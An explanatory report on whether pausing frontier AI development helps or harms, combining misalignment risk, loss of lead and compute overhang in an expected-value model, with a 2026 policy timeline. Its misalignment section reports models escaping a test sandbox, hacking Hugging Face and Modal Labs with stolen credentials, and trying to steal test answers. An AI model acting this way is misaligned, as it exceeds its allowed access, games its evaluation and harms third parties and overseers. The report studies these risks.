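# When pausing frontier AI helps and when it harms: misalignment risk, a lost lead and compute overhang

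## What a pause is and what the dispute is about

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to improving the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems. Existing systems may stay in use. Supporters want time to make AI safe before it grows more powerful. Opponents expect a developer that pauses to lose its lead to one that does not, which may be less careful or under an authoritarian government. Some also worry that a pause would only delay progress, because computing power would keep accumulating and could fuel a burst of development when the pause ends. Whether a pause helps or harms depends on the size of these effects, and informed people give very different estimates of each.

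For years this was mostly an argument among researchers. In 2026 it became a matter of company policy and national politics, after the heads of the largest US AI companies called for slower development and two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their training.

### Stopping, slowing, and who does it

The best-known proposal for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized in March 2023. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days later, explained that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

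A pause is therefore different from a restriction on release. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, and export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Those measures kept finished models from users but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

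Pacing, or a slowdown, means advancing capabilities more slowly than a developer could, without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes it as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming the work, and says it does not mean halting training. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. A company could follow that rule and still improve its models much faster than it does today.

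Who stops matters just as much. A pause is unilateral if one company stops while its rivals at home and abroad carry on, or if all of one country's developers stop while foreign ones carry on. In a mutual pause, the leading rivals stop together. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a mutual pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. A company that stops alone may fall behind a domestic competitor without changing which country leads, but a country that stops alone also puts its national lead at risk. A mutual pause need not change which company or country leads, provided everyone keeps to it.

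### Misalignment, a change of lead, and compute overhang

Misalignment is the risk that an AI system's goals or behavior diverge from what its developers intended. Nolan recounts a recent example in which two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research system, were taking a routine cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

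The episode did little damage and was far from a misalignment catastrophe, in which humans would irreversibly lose control to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. People who worry about such a catastrophe are thinking of similar behavior in a much more capable system.

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and the follower is its closest rival. The raw lead is how many months the follower trails while both keep developing AI. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to match the leader's capabilities if the leader stopped. The two can differ because of diffusion, which is what the follower gains from the leader's work through publication, copying, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or theft.

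Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps pace only by learning from what the leader does. If the leader stops, the follower soon has nothing new to learn from and slows to two-thirds of its old speed, so it needs nine months to close the gap. If it steals the leader's best model instead, it needs almost no time. Amodei has put the usual gap between the frontier AI companies in the United States at only a few months, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). When the gap is that small, even a delay of some weeks can change the companies' order.

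Compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows unusually fast progress afterward. If a company trains no new models for a year but buys enough chips to double its computing power, it can put twice as much into a training run when the pause ends. It might then jump straight to a model that would otherwise have come after one or two intermediate versions, each of which people could have tested and learned from. The overhang would be smaller if the company had also stopped buying chips.

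### Danger per month and danger per step

Some dangers grow with time and others with progress, and a pause affects them differently. State hazard is the danger that a model of a given capability poses for each month it exists. While a powerful model sits on a company's servers, someone may steal or misuse it, or it may slip out of control in ordinary operation. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, measured per unit of capability gained. A new model may behave in ways its predecessor did not, and its developers find out only by training and testing it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of this sort.

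Both are hazard rates: the chance that the catastrophe happens in the next small stretch of time or progress, given that it has not happened yet. Adding them up gives the cumulative hazard, H. With constant rates,

H = (state hazard × months) + (step hazard × units of capability gained)

and the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point along the way is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. Cut the period into many short pieces. To come through the whole period, the world has to come through every piece, so the chance of survival is the product of many numbers just below 1. As the pieces get shorter, that product approaches e^(−H). The rest is the probability of catastrophe.

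If the state hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. Adding the monthly hazards gives 12 percent, which is close, but the error grows as H rises. At 5 percent a month for two years, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent, whereas addition gives an impossible probability of 120 percent.

Now take a step hazard of 0.05 per unit and an advance of four units. H is 0.2 and P is about 18 percent, whether the developer covers the distance in one year or in four. If the same developer also lives with the 1 percent monthly hazard for one year, the hazards add up to 0.32 and the probability comes to about 27 percent. (All of these numbers are invented for the arithmetic; none is an estimate of the real danger.)

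During a pause, nobody takes a step, so no step hazard accrues, but the state hazard of existing models continues. The steps are still ahead when the pause ends, and waiting makes them less dangerous only if somebody has used the time well. Safety productivity measures this as how much a month of safety research lowers the danger from present and later models.

This gain has to be weighed against the added chance of losing the lead. The break-even probability is the added chance at which a pause is worth as much as no pause. Someone whose estimates imply a break-even probability of 10 percentage points should favor a pause that adds 5 points to the chance of losing the lead and oppose one that adds 20.

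### How the dispute became practical

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, was among hundreds who signed the 2023 letter (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The labs did not adopt the six-month halt the letter called for and went on to train far stronger models.

By the summer of 2026 those models were doing much of the labs' own work. In June Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. People feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors and each generation builds the next one faster. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the sandbox escape. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had hacked at least one other company, the cloud provider Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows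 for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the total later passed 1,300. In an early count, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic (roughly 10 percent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (roughly 3 percent) and 199 at Google and its AI lab DeepMind (roughly 2 percent). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent.

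The signatories asked for less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the newer letter.

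In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In early September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, echoed the warning, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

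Then came Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence almost by the hour:

- At 10 a.m. Eastern time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress, though by no more than the US lead over China allows.
- An hour later Musk, whose company had been missing from the July letter, wrote "Dario is right."
- At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier."
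- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct while adding that the details needed work.

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic had promised that day to take one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

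Politicians in Washington responded mostly to the idea of a moratorium, which none of the four executives had requested, though Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later, he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He did see a need for independent auditors and more transparency, and he expected President Trump and President Xi Jinping to discuss AI later that month.

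Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly held that AI labs should answer for what they build but that the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also carried a response from Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. On September 22 Bessent told the labs, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility," as *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported. By October 3 he was criticizing AI "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026).

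In an essay on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until January at the earliest. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and would wait longer if the work fell short of its standards. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, 爱范儿 reported. The essay also proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

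That same day OpenAI proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques mature. It also revealed that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model to do safety work, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the only stops on record have been short or partial, and each was one company's own choice. Anthropic's six-week stop fits the definition of pacing better than the definition of a pause, because the rest of its research continues. OpenAI's September halt was closer to a pause but covered only one model. No country has stopped its developers from training stronger systems, and the leading rivals have not agreed to stop together.

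## How the three estimates combine into one sum

Arguments about stops like the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic often count only one of three effects (misalignment risk, a lost lead and compute overhang). The sum below includes all three. It is this report's own illustration and is much cruder than the published models it borrows from. Its inputs are examples rather than forecasts.

### What goes into the sum

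The sum needs a common scale, on which a good outcome under the cautious leader is worth 1 and a misalignment catastrophe is worth 0. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used the same endpoints in an early mathematical model of an AI race. In that model, a team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team does not care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as disaster when e is 1.

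A catastrophe counts as 0 no matter who causes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players racing to deploy human-level AI, also assumes that a misaligned system harms the player who held back as much as the player who deployed it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Chance of a misalignment catastrophe if the leader does not pause | 5, 20 or 60 percent |
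| r | Share of m that a pause removes | 0.3 |
| o | Chance of catastrophe that a compute overhang adds | 0.01 |
| d | Cost of the delay itself | 0 |
| q | Chance of losing the lead that a pause adds | the unknown |
| n | Chance of a catastrophe if the rival leads | 1.5 × m |
| a | Share of the value lost if the rival leads and no catastrophe follows | 0.5 |

The values of m cover much of the range that experts defend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy), with the heads of some leading AI companies at about 10 to 25 percent. The value of r is even less certain because, as the economist Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody knows how productive safety research is.

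The share a is partly a moral judgment. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* takes a broadly utilitarian view of a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). On that view, some familiar objections to the party matter less in the long run than they seem to. The essay acknowledges that such a future looks considerably worse to a reader who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

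It also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, which is easy to miss. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, W is the winner's advantage, and C is the cost of losing control of the technology. If a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, then stretching their scale so that catastrophe sits at 0 and a safe win stays at 1 gives

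a = W / (1 + C)

Suppose the winner takes everything, so W = 1. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, C is 1 and a is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, C is 9 and a falls to 0.1. Someone who detests the rival can still have a low value of a, because extinction would be so much worse than defeat.

Other choices raise *a*. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country's survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4. A country that survives without control therefore loses four-fifths of the total, so *a* is 0.8. Gan adds that those two values are not based on evidence.

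### Deriving the gain from a pause

Assume for now that the leader would certainly keep its lead if it did not pause. Development then ends well with probability 1 − m, so not pausing is worth 1 − m.

Now suppose the leader pauses and still keeps its lead. The pause removes the share r of the original risk, and the overhang adds o. The remaining chance of catastrophe is m(1 − r) + o, and the outcome is worth

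X = 1 − m(1 − r) − o

If the leader pauses and the rival gets ahead, the world avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − n and then keeps only 1 − a of the value. That outcome is worth

Y = (1 − n)(1 − a)

A pause leads to Y with probability q and to X with probability 1 − q, and the delay costs d in both cases. Its expected value is therefore

(1 − q)X + qY − d = X − q(X − Y) − d

To get the gain from pausing, subtract 1 − m, the value of carrying on. X is larger than 1 − m by exactly mr − o, so

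gain = mr − o − d − q(X − Y)

The term mr is the misalignment risk that the pause removes. Against it stand the overhang, the cost of delay, and the added chance of losing the lead multiplied by what that loss would cost. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even probability:

break-even q = (mr − o − d) / (X − Y)

As long as X is larger than Y, a pause helps if its real q is below this fraction and harms if it is above. The rival appears only in the denominator. If mr is no larger than o + d, the pause fails even without counting the risk from China.

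Leaving terms out of the sum can make a pause look safer than it is. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a forum post defending the PauseAI movement, compares superintelligence by 2034, which it gives a 50 percent chance of going well, with superintelligence in 2100, which it gives a 70 percent chance. It assumes that waiting loses 1 percent of the value of a good future, so the expected value favors waiting by about 7 to 5, and it concludes that no reasonable numbers would reverse the result.

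In the notation above, the post's argument uses m = 0.5 and r = 0.4 and omits the terms for the overhang and the lost lead. Adding them with o = 0.01, n = 0.75 and a = 0.5 gives a break-even q of about 32 percent. A one-year pause should stay well below that, but a single country that stopped until 2100 would almost certainly exceed it. The post's argument therefore works for a worldwide pause but not for a unilateral one.

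If all the leading rivals stop together and stay stopped, q is 0 and the last term disappears, along with n and a. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result from game theory. It compares building superintelligence alone with nobody building it. Let p be the chance of doom, and let winning be worth W, doom −D, and nobody building 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which falls to zero at p = W / (W + D), however bad it would be to lose the race. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is better than building once p exceeds 10 percent.

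### What the numbers give

In the first case, m is 20 percent. A pause with r = 0.3 removes 6 percentage points of risk and the overhang adds 1 back, for a net gain of 0.05. If the leader keeps its lead, the outcome is worth X = 1 − 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.85. The rival would cause a catastrophe with probability 30 percent, so Y = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Losing the lead therefore reduces the value of the outcome by X − Y = 0.50, and the break-even q is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 percent.

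At m = 5 percent the same calculation gives 0.005 / 0.4925, or about 1 percent, so almost any risk to the lead is enough to make a pause not worthwhile. At m = 60 percent it gives 0.17 / 0.52, or about 33 percent, so a pause can be worthwhile even if it puts the lead at substantial risk.

The harm from losing the lead barely changes across these cases, from 0.49 to 0.50 to 0.52. Nearly all of the change in the fraction comes from its numerator, the gain net of overhang, which grows from half a percentage point to 17 points. So two people who agree on how bad it would be for the rival to lead can still disagree about a pause because they disagree about m.

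A modest overhang can decide whether a pause helps or harms when m is low. If o is 0.03 instead of 0.01, a pause at m = 5 percent removes 1.5 points of risk and adds 3, so it is harmful at any q, even with no rival. The same increase in o only lowers the break-even q from 10 to about 6 percent at m = 20 percent, and from 33 to 30 percent at m = 60 percent.

The break-even q is also very sensitive to r. With m at 20 percent and o at 0.01, it doubles to about 20 percent if a pause removes 60 percent of the risk, and falls to about 4 percent if the pause removes 15 percent. If the pause removes only 5 percent, the break-even q is zero, because the overhang adds back as much risk as the pause removes. A loss from delay of d = 0.05 would also wipe out the gain in the main example. d could well be that large if only the interests of people now alive count, as Bostrom (2026) assumes in *Optimal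 Timing for Superintelligence*.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a worked example beyond the table's range. It supposes a 75 percent risk of AI takeover at full speed and about 40 percent under regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China, which implies an r of about 0.47. The rule n = 1.5m would put the rival's risk above 100 percent here, so n is capped at 1. Even if a Chinese lead meant certain catastrophe, a pause with this r and an overhang of 0.01 would break even at a q of about 58 percent.

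### Why the rival's character can matter less when the risk is high

The share a depends on political views more than any other number in the sum, and people disagree strongly about it. How much the disagreement matters depends on m. The table gives the break-even q for a rival whose success would remove a tenth, half or nine-tenths of the value, with the other inputs as in the main example.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
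|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.6% |
| m = 20% | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| m = 60% | 35% | 33% | 30% |

In the top row, the person who trusts the rival can accept about seven times as much risk to the lead as the person who fears the rival. In the bottom row, the two can accept nearly the same amount of risk.

A rival's values shape the future only if the rival's AI stays under its control. If it does not, the outcome is worth 0 under a benign government and under a brutal one. The cost of losing the lead therefore splits into two parts:

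X − Y = [X − (1 − n)] + a(1 − n)

The bracketed term is the loss from the rival's greater danger of catastrophe. The other term is the loss from the rival's character, and it shrinks as n grows. At m = 5 percent, the bracketed term is 0.03 and the character term is 0.46. At m = 60 percent, the rival has only a 10 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the bracketed term is 0.47 and the character term is 0.05. Losing the lead does about as much harm in both cases, but the harm comes mostly from the rival's character in the first and mostly from its greater danger of catastrophe in the second.

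Armstrong and colleagues use the same logic in a simpler model. When every team is equally careful, the benefit of winning is the safety level times the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, winning is worth 0.475 when AI is 95 percent safe and only 0.2 when it is 40 percent safe.

Many people hold views between the two extremes. One commenter in the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributes the harm of a Chinese lead about equally to a higher risk of AI takeover and to a worse future if no takeover happens. With a = 0.5, the two parts of the formula are equal when m is about 33 percent.

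The bottom row of the table depends on the assumption that the rival is 1.5 times as dangerous as the leader. If both had the same 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival would have a 40 percent chance of success, and its character would matter much more. The break-even q would then fall from 81 percent at a = 0.1 to 32 percent at a = 0.9. A high m therefore makes the argument about China's government irrelevant only if the rival is also likely to fail.

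### What the sum leaves out

The estimates are correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of strongly correlated beliefs, one that sees AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species. Someone who moves from one cluster to the other is likely to change several inputs to the sum at once.

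Averaging each input separately can then give the wrong answer. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, m is 5 percent and a pause removes half of it. If it is hard, m is 60 percent and a few months of research remove only a tenth. The pause therefore removes 2.5 points of risk in the easy case and 6 in the hard one, an average of 4.25. Multiplying the average m (32.5 percent) by the average r (0.3) instead gives almost 10 points. With the other inputs as before, the break-even q is about 7 percent, not the 17 percent that the averages give.

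The derivation also assumed that a leader who does not pause keeps its lead for certain. Let q0 be the chance that the rival gets ahead anyway. Not pausing is then worth (1 − q0)(1 − m) + q0Y, and pausing is worth (1 − q0 − q)X + (q0 + q)Y − d. The difference is

gain = (1 − q0)(mr − o) − q(X − Y) − d

With q0 = 0.3 and m = 20 percent, the break-even q falls from 10 to 7 percent, because the leader's safety work does not help in the 30 percent of cases where the rival would have led anyway. The case for pausing is therefore weaker when the lead is weak, although a leader that expects to be overtaken also has less of a lead to lose. This calculation holds n fixed. If the leader publishes its safety research and the rival uses it, n falls too, and the pause is worth more.

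The sum also assumes that the rival only benefits from a pause, whereas a real rival would respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is past the threshold. Each firm weights its profits by the probability of surviving to enjoy them, so one firm's choice to slow down changes what is best for the other, which a fixed q cannot represent.

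The length of the pause also matters. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower trails by six months and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A 12-month unilateral pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, but a longer one lets the follower overtake, so q is 0 up to the twelfth month and 1 after it. Nobody knows the real catch-up time, so in practice q would rise gradually, and a pause might be worthwhile at first and harmful later.

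For example, suppose m is 20 percent and a six-month pause removes a fifth of the risk (r = 0.2) but adds 2 points to the chance of losing the lead (q = 2 percent). With the usual overhang, the pause gains about 0.02. If a second six months raises r only to 0.3 but raises q to 12 percent, the full year loses 0.01. Someone who considered only a year-long pause would reject it and miss the gain from pausing for six months.

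The inputs also depend on when the pause happens. Gan notes that safety research done later may be more productive, but waiting for it leaves earlier dangers unaddressed. AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for late in the process, when AI is advancing fastest and AI systems can help with safety research. A six-month pause can therefore have a different r in 2026 than in 2028, and a different q if the lead has grown or shrunk in between.

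Finally, Y is larger than X if the rival is so much more careful than the leader that its greater safety outweighs whatever is lost through its values. Suppose m is 60 percent, but the rival has only a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a is 0.1. With r and o as before, X is 0.57 and Y is 0.72. Losing the lead then does no harm, and a higher q makes the pause better.

The break-even formula no longer applies here because its denominator is negative. With no cost of delay, the pause gains 0.17 even if q is 0. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post on a similar two-player model, gives the general rule that a developer should shift resources from safety to capabilities only if the proportional fall in its chance of building safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the proportion of value it would lose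 if the rival won.

In the main example at m = 20 percent, a rival's victory is worth 0.35 and the leader's own is worth 0.80, so losing to the rival means a loss of about 56 percent. A shortcut that makes the leader 3 percent less likely to build safe AI and 10 percent more likely to win has a ratio of 0.3, which is below 0.56, so the leader should take it. If the same shortcut makes safe AI 8 percent less likely, the ratio is 0.8 and the leader should not take it. If the rival is so careful that its victory is worth more than the leader's, the loss is negative and no shortcut that reduces safety can pass the test.

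## The case for pausing even if the lead is at risk

People who expect a misalignment catastrophe tend to worry less about losing the lead. If whoever builds superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) will probably lose control of it, winning the race is worth little. In the sum above, carrying on is worth 1 − m to a leader that is certain to win. At m = 95 percent that is 0.05, so the leader has very little to lose if a rival overtakes it.

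### A race nobody wins

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for decades, holds the strongest version of this view. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI says that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would not give a country an advantage over its opponents, because it would kill everyone, including that country's own people.

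MIRI's pessimism comes partly from how developers make AI. A model's behavior depends on billions or trillions of numerical weights set during training. Nobody can reliably tell from these weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers have not even solved easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They think a 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough to halt, and they don't try to prove that alignment will fail.

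Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would also deny AI chips to countries that stay outside. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that losing the US technological lead is one of the downsides.

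The halt could last decades. They write that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The length matters because a high m does not by itself justify a pause. Suppose m is 95 percent, the rival is certain to cause a catastrophe, and the overhang adds 1 point of risk. A pause that removes 30 percent of the risk is worth it unless it adds more than about 85 points to the chance of losing the lead. If alignment is so hard that a few months of research remove only 2 percent of the risk, the break-even falls to about 15 points. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the problem can therefore favor a long pause and see little use in a short one.

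### A calculation in favor of waiting

The activist group PauseAI's argument does not depend on anything like MIRI's certainty. PauseAI (2024) calls for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI's *FAQ* cites an average estimate of 14 percent for very bad outcomes among AI researchers, and compares this to boarding a plane whose engineers gave it a 14 percent chance of crashing. The comparison leaves out rivals, because a passenger can avoid the crash by not boarding, but people in a country that refuses to build superintelligence can still be killed by someone else's.

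The expected-value calculation discussed above, from a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same omission. Its full inputs are in dollars:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that superintelligence goes well if it arrives by 2034 | 50% |
| Chance that it goes well if it arrives in 2100 | 70% |
| A future without superintelligence | $0, the baseline |
| A future in which superintelligence goes wrong | −$10^18 (a trillion lives at $1 million each) |
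| A future in which it goes well by 2034 | $10^26 (the yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths) |
| Cost of waiting 66 years for a good outcome | $10^24 |

Building by 2034 is then worth 0.5 × 10^26 − 0.5 × 10^18, or about $5 × 10^25. Waiting until 2100 is worth 0.7 × (10^26 − 10^24) − 0.3 × 10^18, or about $6.9 × 10^25, which the post rounds to $7 × 10^25.

Most of these astronomical numbers have almost no influence on the result. Making the loss if AI goes wrong a million times larger would change either total by at most 1 percent. The size of the prize cancels out as long as the value lost by waiting stays at 1 percent of it. Building early would become the better choice only if that share rose to about 29 percent.

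The result depends on how much waiting raises the chance of success. With the post's other numbers, waiting is better if it raises that chance from 50 percent to anything above 50.5. The post uses a gain of 20 points but does not derive it. Readers start with whatever chance of success they give superintelligence in 2034 and add 20 points or more for 2100, on the premise that decades of research would help. A reader who thinks alignment research can advance only by studying stronger models has no reason to add those points.

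One commenter objected that civilization might collapse before 2100 for some other reason. The post's author doubted that this would change the conclusion. On the post's numbers, the chance of such a collapse would have to be about 28 percent to change it.

### The argument against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take the rival into account and argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

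They start by granting what advocates of racing believe, which is that AGI is feasible soon and gives whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage," or enough power to dominate the world. On this view, a country's security depends on who gets AGI first, and other countries are racing or will be. These assumptions make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows one country's payoffs, which the authors revise as their argument proceeds.

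| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the model, the payoff of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A misaligned AI might take over, a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI, or a small group might use a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power. Technical alignment research does not solve the last two, and the political work that might solve them, such as passing laws or negotiating with China, is slow.

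A race also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behavior, and a test helps only if the developer can stop and accept the delay when a model fails it. If development runs twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

The payoff of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the prize may be smaller than advocates think. AI may improve gradually enough that a country would need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rival. Such a lead is hard to keep when the rival can steal the model or attack the data center that runs it. Rapid self-improvement might open a large gap, but it would also make human control of the winning AI less likely.

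Finally, mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because the countries can cooperate on safety, with inspections and sanctions to enforce compliance. The authors also consider deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any rival project that races toward superintelligence. They are unsure about it because sabotage could escalate toward nuclear war and would not permanently stop progress in chips and algorithms.

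This last change affects the result more than the other two. In the first three rows of the table, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. In the fourth, it does better by holding back if the other side does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both players prefer to cooperate but each wants to be confident that the other will. Taken literally, the final numbers favor holding back if the chance that the other side will do the same is more than one in three. The authors warn, though, that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

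They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They add that extinction may be far worse than an adversary's victory. If that pushed the payoff of a mutual race below 0, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race. MIRI thinks everyone dies unless both sides hold back, which would make the other three outcomes about equally bad.

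### Plan A

The most detailed picture of such cooperation is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a course of action called Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. Under Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs, confined to guarded data centers, then work on alignment, and development toward superintelligence resumes in 2040. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

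Most of the period before 2035 is therefore pacing, and the pace is fast, with the scenario's economy growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33.

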